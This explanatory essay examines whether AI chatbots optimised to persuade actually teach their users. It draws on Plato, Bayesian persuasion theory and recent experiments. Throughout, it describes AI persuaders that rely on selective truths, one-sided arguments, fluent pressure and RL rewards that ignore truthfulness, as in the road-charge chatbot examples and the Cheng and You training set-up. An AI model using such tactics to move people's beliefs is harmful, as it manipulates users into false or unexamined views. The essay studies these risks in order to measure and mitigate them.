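# AI Systems Optimised to Persuade, and Whether Their Users Learn

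## What is AI persuasion, and what would it mean to learn from it?

AI persuasion is the use of AI, in practice mostly chatbots, to change what people believe, favour or do. Political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use chatbots to hold text conversations with voters (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). Some of this influence is welcome. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) points out that people seek out coaching and weight-loss services partly to be persuaded. Most experiments measure how much a conversation persuades people. Whether those people also know or understand more afterwards is a separate question that is harder to answer.

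Take an invented case. Maya lives in a town whose council wants to charge drivers for entering the centre. On a scale from 0 (completely against) to 100 (completely in favour) she puts herself at 42. She then spends nine minutes typing back and forth with a chatbot that has instructions to win her over. She reads that a similar charge in the next town cut traffic by a fifth, and that the shops there lost no trade. She objects that her mother cannot walk far, and the reply describes an exemption for disabled drivers. After seven exchanges she puts herself at 52. (Seven exchanges and nine minutes were the average in a large British study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*.)

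Maya could have ended up with the same rating of 52 for several reasons. If traffic in the next town really did fall by a fifth, she may have learned a fact. If it didn't, she may have acquired a false belief. Or she may not have absorbed the claims at all, but decided that anything that replied so quickly and fluently, with so many figures, was probably right. She may also have tired of thinking up objections that the AI answered instantly, and moved her rating ten points to get to the end. These explanations can also occur together. For example, she might have learned a true claim about traffic, believed a false one about shops, and deferred to the AI on much else.

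Maya's support for the charge is not true or false in the way the traffic figure is. She could learn every true thing in the conversation and stay at 42, because her mother's trips matter more to her than the traffic does. A person's opinion can also change without her learning anything.

### Belief without knowledge

The problem dates back at least to Plato's *Gorgias* (W.R.M. Lamb's translation, 1925), a dialogue from around 380 BC. Socrates asks Gorgias, a famous teacher of rhetoric, what his art does. Gorgias answers that it persuades judges in the courts, statesmen in the council and citizens in the Assembly. Socrates replies that this doesn't single out rhetoric, because an arithmetic teacher also persuades when he convinces pupils of things about odd and even numbers. He then asks which sort of persuasion the orator produces.

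Socrates then argues (454c to 455a in the standard numbering) that learning something differs from believing it, because there can be false belief but not false knowledge. Yet people who have learned and people who merely believe have both been persuaded, so there must be two forms of persuasion, one that produces belief without knowledge and one that produces knowledge. Gorgias agrees that orators in law courts produce the first kind. Socrates adds that they could hardly do more, because nobody could "in a short while instruct such a mass of people" in matters so important.

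Socrates treats teaching as a kind of persuading, so finding that a chatbot persuades people leaves open whether it also teaches them. He also distinguishes true belief from knowledge, and one of Gorgias's boasts shows why the difference matters. Gorgias says he has often gone with his brother, a doctor, to see patients who refused medicine or surgery, and has persuaded them where the doctor failed. A patient who gave in may well have believed, correctly, that the treatment would help. But he learned no medicine from Gorgias, and presumably he would have given in just as readily if Gorgias had recommended the wrong drug.

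The point about crowds applies poorly to chatbots. A chatbot talks with one person at a time and can answer that person's objections, which is closer to a lesson than to a speech before the Assembly. The "short while" does apply, since nine minutes is not long to learn to understand a transport policy.

### Persuasion, manipulation and teaching

Persuasion is communication meant to move someone towards a chosen belief, attitude or action, by any means short of force. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses the word more narrowly, for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of the research, prefer the wider sense because a person or an AI system instructed to change a stranger's mind is likely to mix honest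 and dishonest methods. The wider sense also lets us say that Maya was persuaded without prejudging how it happened.

Persuasion in Simon's sense is also called rational persuasion. It works by giving listeners reasons they can inspect and reject. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny.

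Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, pressuring them or bypassing their judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) illustrates it with Irving, who has tried and failed to give Tonya reasons to do what he wants. He might exaggerate the advantages, make her feel guilty, nag her, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. Philosophers disagree about what these tactics have in common. Some say that manipulation is hidden influence, but nagging is easy to notice. The disagreement matters most for the ethics of AI influence.

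In practice, rational persuasion is hard to separate from manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise but also shames the client about their body. Jones and Bergen mention a subtler case, the selective use of facts. Suppose that shops did badly in four of the five towns that introduced a charge like the one in Maya's town, and that the chatbot mentioned only the fifth. Every sentence she read would be true and checkable, but she would end up with a less accurate picture of how such charges affect shops, which matters for her decision.

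Even honest reasons can lead to a bad result when information is incomplete. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine someone who is persuaded by sound arguments to give a child a nutritious meal, and who has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

Teaching is communication meant to leave the learner with true beliefs, understanding or skill, whatever the teacher would like them to conclude. It differs from persuasion with a fixed target, which aims at a particular conclusion. A teacher who explained the road charge to Maya could be content if she finished at 30, provided that she understood the scheme better, but a campaigner for the charge could not. Formal models of communication make this difference in aims exact. Learning is a gain in true belief, understanding or skill that the person keeps and can use without the AI. Maya has not learned from a true sentence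 if she has forgotten it by the evening, or from an argument if she can follow it only with the chatbot's text in front of her.

An attitude is how favourably someone regards a thing, such as a policy, a party or a product, while a belief is about how things are. Experiments on AI persuasion mostly measure attitudes, by asking people how far they agree with a statement. This is one reason their results alone provide little evidence about learning.

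These definitions describe persuasion as communication *meant* to do something, which makes them hard to apply to AI systems of this sort, because researchers dispute whether such systems have intentions at all. Jones and Bergen show how to avoid this dispute by explaining persuasive output without any claim about what the system wants. A system's output may look persuasive because its training text contained a lot of persuasive writing, because developers rewarded it for persuading people, or because someone instructed it to persuade.

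### What it means to optimise for persuasion

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next, after training on text that often runs to hundreds of billions of words or more. A prompt is the text that the model works from, including standing instructions that the user may never see. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on examples that developers chose. A reward model is a second model that predicts a score for each possible reply, such as how much it will persuade the listener. In reinforcement learning, the model produces replies, and the training procedure makes high-scoring ones more likely.

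Optimising a system for persuasion means using any of these tools to increase how much the listener's mind changes. The simplest way is to add one line to a prompt. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models only the instruction to be as persuasive as possible. They also fine-tuned models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round, and trained a reward model to pick the most promising of at least twelve candidate replies at each turn.

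That score doesn't account for truth unless someone includes it. A developer could use the same tools but score replies by how well students did in a test a month later, and the result would be more like a tutor.

### The standard experiment

Nearly all the experimental evidence on AI persuasion comes from variations on one design. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, worked on the 2025 version. Paid volunteers in the United Kingdom first passed a short writing test. Each was then given a random political issue, rated their agreement with three statements about it from 0 to 100, and explained their view in their own words. Software randomly assigned them to a persuasive treatment, usually a conversation of two to ten turns, or to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Everyone then rated the same statements again. The persuasive effect is the difference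 between the two groups' average final ratings.

The difference between Maya's first and second ratings could have causes other than the conversation. People rarely give exactly the same number twice, and having to write down the reasons for an opinion may be enough to shift it. These things happen in the control group as well. Because people are assigned to the two groups at random, the groups should be alike on average in everything except the conversation, so a difference between them beyond what chance would produce can be attributed to the conversation. Analysts also adjust statistically for the first rating, which removes much of the noise caused by people starting out with different views.

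The meaning of a persuasion result depends on what the control group does, so two studies can both report a five-point effect and have found different things. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which compared AI with human persuaders, control participants chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. Any effect of talking to a chatbot for a few minutes therefore cancelled out. The researchers also did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or a machine. Akbulut and colleagues instead had control participants turn over static information cards that favoured one side, as the chatbot did. Their comparison measures what a one-sided conversation adds to one-sided reading.

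Even a well-run study has two weaknesses. First, some people leave before the final rating (between 3.5 and 5 per cent in the 2026 experiments). If stubborn people leave the persuasive conversation more often than the control chat, the chatbot will look more persuasive than it is. In the 2025 study, the researchers checked for this by rerunning the analysis with every missing person counted as unmoved, and their main results held. Second, people may politely give the answer they think the experimenter wants. Someone who has just read ten minutes of argument for one side can guess what that answer is, while someone who has chatted about a neutral topic gets no such hint, so the control group does not remove the problem.

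Many of these studies also ask participants how much they learned from the conversation. The answer measures felt learning, a person's own report that a conversation taught them something. Maya might report learning a lot after reading several false statistics, since she has no reason to doubt them.

### Reading the numbers

Suppose 400 people in Maya's town take part in such an experiment, 200 with the persuasive chatbot and 200 in the control group. Both groups start with an average rating of 45. Afterwards the control group averages 46 and the chatbot group 56. The persuasive effect is the difference between these two averages, 10 percentage points, which here means 10 steps on the 100-step scale. It does not mean that one person in ten changed sides. Percentage points are also different from per cent. If a better prompt raised the effect from 10 points to 12, that would be an increase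 of 2 points, or 20 per cent.

Simon compares a ten-point shift to being mildly opposed to beer when you walk into a bar and lukewarm about it after a chat with the barman.

Some studies report effects in standard deviations instead. The standard deviation measures how widely people's ratings spread around their average. If it is 25 points in this example, the effect is 10 divided by 25, or 0.4 standard deviations. This helps compare studies that used different scales, but the same ten-point shift looks larger among people who mostly agreed to begin with.

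With only 400 people, the result also depends partly on chance, because a different 400 would have given a somewhat different answer. A confidence interval measures this uncertainty, and here the 95 per cent interval runs from about 5 to 15 points. If the researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 per cent of those intervals would contain the true average effect. Four times as many participants would make the interval half as wide, but would not correct any bias from politeness or a badly chosen control group.

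The effect is an average, and very different individual changes could produce it. Leaving aside the control group's one-point drift, all 200 people in the chatbot group might have moved ten points, or 40 of them might have moved fifty points while the other 160 did not move. Each person's ratings would help distinguish these cases. To find out whether any of the 40 had learned something, the researchers would have to ask them a question with a right answer.

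## How do persuading and teaching differ in theory?

A persuader and a teacher can use the same facts, and sometimes the same sentences. Economists and cognitive scientists have built mathematical models of both. The models differ mainly in what the speaker wants the listener to believe or do, and in how much the listener knows about that goal. All of them treat beliefs as probabilities, and most assume that listeners update them by Bayes' rule. By this rule, the new probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its old probability multiplied by how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. That likelihood depends partly on who selected the evidence, so true evidence can mislead a listener who is wrong about how the speaker chose it.

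### Choosing which truths to tell

Suppose doctors have tried a new treatment on ten patients and it worked for five of them. A speaker knows all ten results and may report any four, but must not lie. A persuader who wants hospitals to adopt the treatment reports four successes, while a teacher reports two successes and two failures.

At first, the listener considers every success rate for the treatment, from 0 to 1, equally likely (a uniform prior). Suppose she naively takes the report as four results picked at random. By Bayes' rule, the success rate she should then expect is the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of results plus two. Both reports are true, but after the persuader's she expects (4 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 5/6, or about 83 per cent. After the teacher's she expects (2 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 1/2, which matches the rate in the ten trials.

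Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, put the teacher's choice in general form. The teacher knows the true hypothesis h and picks data d with a probability proportional to

P(h | d)^α

where P(h | d) is the learner's belief in h after seeing d. The number α measures how strongly the teacher favours helpful data. At α = 0 the teacher picks at random from the data that fit h, and as α grows the teacher sticks to the most helpful data. If the treatment's true success rate is one half, two successes and two failures give that rate six times as much weight in the learner's mind (strictly, six times the probability density) as four successes do.

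Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, describe persuaders with a similar formula. They write w for the true state of the world and w* for the state that the speaker wants the listener to believe in. The speaker scores each possible utterance u as

ln P(w | u) + β · ln P(w* | u)

and tends to choose utterances with high scores. The first term is higher when the listener's belief is closer to the truth, and the second when it is closer to the target. The number β measures how much the speaker cares about the target. At β = 0 only the truth counts, and the speaker behaves much like Shafto and colleagues' teacher.

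When the target happens to be true, both terms favour the same utterances, and the persuader's audience learns something. A single conversation about a true claim therefore can't show whether the speaker is a teacher or a persuader. The difference appears when the facts change. If the treatment had worked for only four of sixteen patients, the teacher would have reported one success and three failures, while the persuader would have reported the same four successes as before.

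Shafto and colleagues' learner also gains from knowing that a teacher picked the examples. They tested this with 73 students in a game where a teacher marks points on a board as inside or outside a hidden rectangle, and a learner tries to draw the rectangle. Students in the teacher's role mostly put inside points in the corners and outside points just beyond the edges. Students who believed that a teacher had picked two inside points drew rectangles with those points near the corners, while students who had picked the points themselves did not. A learner needs six particular points to be certain of the rectangle, and getting them all from random marking could take a long time, but a learner who trusts the teacher can make a good guess from two.

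The shortcut works only if the teacher knows the answer and wants the learner to reach it. If a persuader chose the two points to make the rectangle look small, the trusting learner would make a worse mistake than one who assumed nothing about how the points were chosen.

### Persuading someone who knows what you want

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked whether a persuader can still gain when the listener is perfectly rational and knows exactly what the persuader wants. In their main example, a prosecutor wants convictions whether or not the defendants are guilty. The judge values correct convictions and correct acquittals equally, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty.

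The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert. The judge knows what investigation he chose, and the law requires him to report its full outcome. She acquits everyone if he doesn't investigate, and convicts 30 per cent of defendants if his investigation always reveals the truth.

He does best with a deliberately blurred test that gives the result "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. For 100 defendants, the results are as follows.

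| | Result "guilty" | Result "innocent" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty defendants | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Innocent defendants | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Of the 60 defendants with a "guilty" result, 30 are guilty. The judge therefore believes each of them is guilty with probability 0.5, which is just enough to convict. She knows the other 40 are innocent. She convicts 60 per cent of defendants although she knows only 30 per cent are guilty.

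The judge has not made a mistake. Her average belief in guilt after the test is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which is the true share. Kamenica and Gentzkow use the term Bayes plausibility for the condition that a rational listener's average belief after any test must equal her belief before it. The persuader controls only how her beliefs spread around that average. The prosecutor gains because the judge convicts once her belief reaches 0.5. His test raises her belief to exactly 0.5 for as many defendants as possible and lowers it to 0 for the rest, which loses him no convictions because she would have acquitted them anyway. If the test gave one more innocent defendant a "guilty" result, the probability of guilt in that group would drop below one half and she would acquit all 61.

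Without the test, the judge acquits everyone and is right in 70 cases out of 100. With it, she correctly convicts 30 people and correctly acquits 40, so she is still right in 70 cases. Her beliefs do become more accurate. If guilt counts as 1 and innocence as 0, the average squared gap between her belief and the truth falls from 0.21 to 0.15. The man who designed the test did not want to teach her, and although she learned something from it, he designed it so that what she learned was of no use to her.

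Bayes plausibility also affects how we should interpret experiments. The prosecutor gained because the judge had only two options. If she had reported her belief on a scale from 0 to 100, no test could have raised her average rating. Similarly, if a chatbot argues for many factual claims, some true and some false, the average rating should not rise among rational people who know its aim and whose starting beliefs are accurate on average. If it does, either they gave one-sided evidence too much weight or they had underrated the claims to begin with. This reasoning doesn't apply directly to attitudes, such as support for a road charge.

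### What protects the judge

The judge is not harmed because the prosecutor commits to a test before he sees the result, he can't misreport the result, and she knows his aim. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that real persuaders sometimes meet these conditions. American prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the accused, and drug companies must submit a trial's design to the regulator before the trial starts. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that the outcome stays the same if the prosecutor can hide results, provided that the judge knows which test he ran and can verify whatever he tells her. She can then treat silence as a bad sign for his case.

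A chatbot's user usually doesn't know which facts the chatbot left out or how it chose the rest. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) offers a partial remedy, in which a language model acting as persuader explains within the conversation how its information relates to the facts. But the explanation is only text, so the user has to trust that it is accurate.

The order of moves also matters. *Information Bargaining* (2025) argues that the persuader's advantage comes partly from making the first proposal, not only from having private information, and tests with two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, supported this. In the prosecutor's case, suppose the judge could commit in advance to convicting only when guilt is at least 90 per cent likely. The prosecutor would then have to design a much more accurate test, which gave a "guilty" result to no more than three innocent people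 in every 100 defendants. The judge would be right in 97 cases instead of 70.

### When talk is cheap

Take away the prosecutor's commitment and his duty to report honestly, and he is left with what economists call cheap talk: messages that cost nothing to send and that nobody can verify. He would call every defendant guilty, so the judge would learn nothing from his words and would acquit everyone. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of a course at MIT, states the general result. If the speaker always wants the same one of two actions, no equilibrium conveys any information. (An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that neither side could improve on by changing its own part.)

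*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), whose model founded this literature, showed that cheap talk can still inform when the two sides' interests partly overlap. Suppose a mechanic knows how much a customer ought to spend on her car, and any sum from £0 to £1,000 is equally likely. He would like her to spend £100 more than she ought to. If she believed his exact figures, he would add £100 to each, so she can't believe them. But he can credibly tell her whether the right sum is below or above £300. She then spends £150 or £650, the middle of the range he indicates. If the right sum is exactly £300, he would like her to spend £400, which is £250 from either amount, so he is indifferent between the two messages. If the right sum is lower, he prefers that she spend £150, and if it is higher, £650, so he tells the truth.

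In Crawford and Sobel's model, speakers always end up communicating in ranges like these. The closer the speaker's interests are to the listener's, the finer the ranges can be. The mechanic could credibly distinguish seven ranges if he wanted her to overspend by only £10, but he couldn't credibly tell her anything if he wanted her to overspend by £250 or more.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and disclosure games at the other. In disclosure games, speakers may withhold information but can't lie, as in the treatment example. Chatbots fall in between, because they can state falsehoods but their users can check some of what they write. When users can't check its claims, a chatbot with a known and fixed target resembles the prosecutor who calls everyone guilty, and a fully rational user would ignore those claims. People in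 persuasion experiments do change their views, so either they find many of the claims believable for other reasons or they are less suspicious than the theory assumes.

### How listeners discount a motivated speaker

In the example of the treatment that worked for five patients out of ten, the listener might instead know how the persuader chose what to report. From four reported successes, she can then conclude only that the treatment worked at least four times. Averaging over the possibilities from four successes to ten, she expects a success rate of 2/3, which is lower than the naive listener's 5/6 but still above the true 1/2. If the persuader could report as many results as he liked, he would report all five successes. She would then infer that the other five patients had not improved and arrive at 1/2, as the teacher's pupil did.

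Suspicion of this kind can make favourable evidence backfire. If a prosecutor calls only one witness, who gives circumstantial evidence, a juror may conclude that the prosecutor has nothing better and become more convinced that the defendant is innocent. Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect. Barnett and colleagues predicted that it would appear mainly in people who expect speakers to lead with their strongest evidence.

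They tested this with a game called the Stick Contest, which 723 people completed. A judge must decide whether five sticks she can't see, each between one and nine inches long, average more or less than five inches. One contestant earns a reward if she decides "longer", and the other if she decides "shorter". Each contestant sees all five sticks and may show her one. Suppose the contestant arguing for "longer" shows a six-inch stick. If he picked it at random, the other four should average five inches, and the best estimate for the average of all five is 5.2. If he picked the longest one, the other four are all shorter than six inches and should average about 3.5, so the best estimate falls to 4.

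Before judging, participants said which stick from a sample set they expected a contestant to show. Two thirds expected the strongest. When these people saw weak evidence, such as the six-inch stick, their average belief in that contestant's side fell to 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral, while the average for the rest stayed at 50.1. The researchers did not assign people to these groups at random, and they note that people who expected weaker evidence may simply have paid less attention. Their model of suspicious listeners also fitted the data only slightly better than the best model without social reasoning.

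Other experiments point to a different cause. New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) described a study in which people rated the chance of a Republican election win at 56.3 out of 100 after reading weak evidence for it, and at 64.8 without that evidence. The researchers suggested that people had focused on the one weak cause and forgotten the others. Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman said their second experiment ruled out the idea that people were inferring a lack of stronger evidence, according to *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, an online article about their experiments. Both explanations could be right in different settings, since the Stick Contest has no other causes for people to forget.

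Either way, discounting gives people only limited protection against a persuasive chatbot. Participants in the Stick Contest knew what each contestant stood to gain, but a chatbot's user may not have that kind of information. A chatbot that can produce many strong-sounding claims also doesn't have to use weak ones.

### Careful and shallow thinking

The listeners in these models give every message their full attention, but real listeners often don't. In the 1980s the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed the elaboration likelihood model, which describes two routes to a changed attitude. People who are able and motivated to think about a message take the central route and weigh its arguments. People who are tired, distracted or uninterested take the peripheral route and rely on cues such as the speaker's credentials or the number of arguments. The two routes are the ends of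 a scale, and most people fall between them.

An experiment published in 1981 by Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman shows how to tell the routes apart. Students heard a case for making all final-year students pass a comprehensive exam. Some believed the university might introduce it the following year, while others believed it would come only in ten years. Those who might have to sit the exam responded mainly to the strength of the arguments. The others responded more to whether the case came from an education commission or a high-school class.

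The model also predicts that attitudes formed by the central route last longer, resist counterarguments better and guide behaviour more. If Maya thought hard about the road charge, her new rating of 52 should stay about the same over the week, even if her neighbour objects. If she was mostly impressed by how quickly the figures came, it may drift back towards 42. But lasting change doesn't prove learning, because people who think carefully about false statistics they can't check may end up with a false belief that is unusually hard to change.

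Economists have begun to add such effects to their models. *Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025) combines Bayesian persuasion with framing, meaning wording that affects beliefs in ways that need not follow Bayes' rule. The persuader chooses the framing before learning the facts, so he would use the same wording whether the defendant was guilty or innocent. The listener therefore can't learn anything about the case from the wording, even if it changes her beliefs.

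### Turning the theory into training

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used Bayesian persuasion to build environments in which language models practise persuading other language models. They took claims from four collections of human arguments, including posts from Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, where people invite others to change their minds. One model argues for a claim, and a listener model then picks one of seven positions, from strongly oppose (1) to strongly support (7). The persuader's score is how many points the listener has moved towards supporting the claim. Developers can also train on human responses, which is closer to how a persuasive chatbot would be used.

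They first tested existing models on 475 cases, with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, as the listener. After one message, the gains were close to zero. After three rounds, DeepSeek's R1 had moved the listener by 1.27 points on average, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 1.04 and OpenAI's GPT-4o by 0.62. Persuasion generally worked better when the listener began with medium or high confidence in the claim. The most common tactics were citing evidence, appealing to credibility and describing consequences.

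Cheng and You then used reinforcement learning to train an even smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, on about 2,700 cases. Its average gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38. The improvement carried over to listeners it had not trained against. With Mistral-7B, for example, the gain rose from 1.34 to as much as 1.67. But changing the listener made far more difference than the training did. The untrained persuader moved Mistral-7B more than six times as far as it moved Llama-3.1-8B, so a high score can depend more on how easily the listener is persuaded than on the persuader's skill.

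The training set-up also lacks most of the protections that Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge had. The persuader learns the facts first and can then write anything, without committing to a rule for disclosing them, so the set-up is closer to cheap talk. In the paper's formal description, the listener receives the message, the starting beliefs and its own goals, but not the persuader's goals. The listener's parameters also stay fixed during training, so it can't learn from experience to distrust a persuader that always pushes one way. Cheng and You describe their framework as focused on truthful persuasion that benefits the listener, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the persuader's claims are true.

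To check whether the simulated listeners behaved plausibly, 45 people read 149 transcripts and judged whether the listener had changed its position in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount. On the whole, they thought it had. But a listener's reaction can look reasonable to an onlooker who has no way of knowing what the persuader left out.

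## How can an experiment tell learning from mere influence?

Ratings before and after a conversation show how much a listener's opinion changed, but not why. Measuring Maya's ten-point change more precisely would not reveal whether she learned something or just deferred to the chatbot. To tell the difference, researchers have to ask her other questions and control which side the chatbot argues.

### What a single rating leaves out

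Several papers from 2026 criticise persuasion research for relying on one outcome, measured once. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, point out that a conversation can change only part of a person's response. Someone may find an argument compelling but keep her old view, or say that it influenced her but not act on it. They therefore recorded several outcomes from 770 Italian adults, who each talked with a language model once a week for four weeks. These included conviction, self-reported change of opinion, and how people would split a hypothetical €100 with a charity.

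An AI's effect on people's attitudes may not predict its effect on their behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type and found no correlation between how far they changed attitudes and how far they changed behaviour. But measuring behaviour doesn't show whether people learned anything either, since people also sign petitions out of guilt or to end a conversation.

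In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) want researchers to record whether people verify a chatbot's claims, defer to it or weigh the evidence. If Maya looked up the traffic figures halfway through, that would appear in a log of her browsing but not in her rating. They also read transcripts from a 2024 experiment with DebunkBot, a chatbot that tries to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Some of the people it failed to convince left angry, and one wrote "I can't argue with a computer." An average change in belief hides these people, who may even have become surer of their original belief. Researchers can find possible explanations like this in transcripts, but they need an experiment to test them.

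### Two equally persuasive chatbots

Suppose researchers pick 20 factual claims about road charges, ten true and ten false. Listeners' average belief in each kind starts at 50 out of 100. Chatbot A argues for the true claims and against the false ones, while Chatbot B argues for every claim. Each chatbot moves listeners' average belief 10 points towards the side it argues.

| | Belief in true claims | Belief in false claims | Discernment |
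|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| After chatbot A | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| After chatbot B | 60 | 60 | 0 |

Discernment is how much more a person believes true claims than false ones. It rises by 20 points with A and not at all with B, although the two are equally persuasive.

A's listeners benefit from having more accurate beliefs, but the improvement may be due entirely to A and not to their own judgement. A credulous listener might move 10 points towards whatever a chatbot argues, without weighing any of it. Her discernment would rise by 20 points with A and fall by 20 with a chatbot that argued only for falsehoods. She is like Gorgias's patient, who would have taken the wrong drug just as readily.

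To test whether listeners can tell true claims from false ones themselves, researchers have to choose at random, for each claim, which side the chatbot argues. The credulous listener then ends at 60 on the half of the true claims that the chatbot supports and at 40 on the half it disputes, an average of 50. She also averages 50 on the false claims, so her discernment stays at 0.

A more careful listener might move 14 points when the chatbot argues for the truth and only 6 when it argues for a falsehood. Arguing against a false claim counts as arguing for the truth. Her belief in the true claims averages (64 + 44) / 2 = 54, and in the false ones (36 + 56) / 2 = 46. Her discernment has risen by 8 points, which equals 14 minus 6. This difference is truth sensitivity, or how much further people move when the same persuader argues for the truth than when it argues for a falsehood.

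*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used a design of this kind. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-5. On the last question, the adviser always argued for the option the participant had rejected. Half of the participants had started with the right answer, so the adviser argued for the truth about half the time. If participants had been equally easy to move towards true and false answers, accuracy would have stayed at 50 per cent, but it rose to 61 per cent. Accuracy rose more on the four earlier questions, from 50 to 69 per cent, but advisers were right on about three quarters of those, so participants who simply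 believed them would also have improved.

### How truth sensitivity can mislead

Truth sensitivity depends partly on what people knew beforehand. Jones and colleagues pooled their four experiments and estimated that AI advisers gained only about 1 percentage point from arguing for the truth among people who were 50 per cent confident in their first answer, compared with about 17 points among people who were 90 per cent confident. Most of the larger gain came from people who were confident in a correct answer and kept it. They may have been relying on what they already knew more than judging the new arguments well. Two studies of the same chatbot could therefore report very different truth sensitivity just because one asked easier questions.

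The AI can also behave differently on the two sides. In these experiments it gave up its assigned position in 8 per cent of the conversations where it had to argue for a falsehood, but in only one of the 1,467 where it had to argue for the truth. When it gave up, its success rate with people who had disagreed with it fell from 71 to 8 per cent. Some of the apparent truth sensitivity may therefore come from the AI's tendency to abandon false positions. Researchers can't just discard those conversations, because some participants may have forced the AI to concede by arguing well.

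True answers might also persuade more often just because they look more plausible. To check this, Jones and colleagues gave some participants a hint that named an answer without any argument. Among people who never learned the correct answers, true hints persuaded 25 per cent and false ones 32 per cent, so plausibility alone gave true answers no advantage. True answers did persuade more often than false ones in conversation, which suggests that something in the exchange of arguments helped them, although the analysis was exploratory.

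### Questions to ask afterwards

Truth sensitivity measures how people respond to arguments, but not what they retain. A day later, researchers could ask Maya to list the reasons she remembers for and against the road charge, without rereading the transcript. If she can't name any, she may well have deferred to the chatbot or just wanted to finish. If she names several, researchers still have to check whether they are true, and she may be repeating phrases she doesn't understand. Poor recall doesn't rule out learning, because people often remember a conclusion after forgetting the evidence for it.

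Transfer, which means applying what someone has learned to new cases without the AI's help, is better evidence of understanding. Researchers might describe another town, with few buses and a large shopping centre just outside the charging zone, and ask Maya what a charge would do there. If she understood how charges change people's journeys, she could work out that some shoppers would drive to the shopping centre instead, which she couldn't do just by remembering that traffic fell by a fifth. The result depends heavily on the case researchers choose, because people can answer from memory if it closely resembles the original, and even those who learned something will fail if it is too different. The control group has to take the same test, since some people could have worked out the answer without any conversation.

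Suppose the council publishes a corrected count showing that traffic in the next town fell by only 5 per cent. If Maya's belief rests on evidence, she should now expect less from the charge. But someone who agrees with whoever spoke last would also expect less. To tell these two kinds of people apart, researchers could show other participants a weak objection, such as one angry letter from a shopkeeper. Good learners should change their views a lot in response to the corrected count and very little in response to the letter. Resistance to counterarguments on its own therefore doesn't show learning, since a person can resist sound ones too.

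Researchers can also ask the original question again weeks or months later. An effect that persists is unlikely to be a passing mood or a wish to be polite. Hackenburg and colleagues make this argument about their 2026 experiments, in which the AI's average effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The argument is a good one for the 1.9 points that remained, but the other 11 could have been real persuasion that faded, politeness, or some of each. Persistence also doesn't prove learning, because people can keep false beliefs and forget true ones. Finally, the people who answer the follow-up may differ from those who don't.

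### When answers don't reflect beliefs

These tests assume that people answer sincerely and on their own. People may instead change their answers to fit what they guess the researcher wants, which is called a demand effect. To reduce it, researchers can present the follow-up as an unrelated survey, or give people a real choice, such as whether to donate their own money. They can also tell a randomly chosen group which result they expect. If that hardly changes the group's answers, demand effects probably explain little of the main result. For factual questions, researchers can pay for correct answers, but this also gives people a reason to look them up.

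*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) shows that measured persuasion can depend heavily on the setting. A single conversation openly devoted to a policy, inside a survey, moved people's views by 0.36 standard deviations, while eight weeks of persuasion slipped into other conversations had little effect. Demand effects may explain part of the gap, since survey participants could more easily guess what the researchers were after. Exposure may also explain part of it, since people in the eight-week experiment saw persuasive messages fairly rarely. The comparison doesn't separate these explanations.

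Inattentive people add noise, and those who answer at random pull measured discernment towards zero because, on average, they rate true and false claims alike. Jones and colleagues mixed easy questions in with the hard ones, including how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". In their first experiment, they excluded 14 of 140 people for getting at least one easy question wrong. They asked these questions before any conversation because a conversation may tire people out, and excluding those who stopped paying attention afterwards may leave groups that are no longer comparable.

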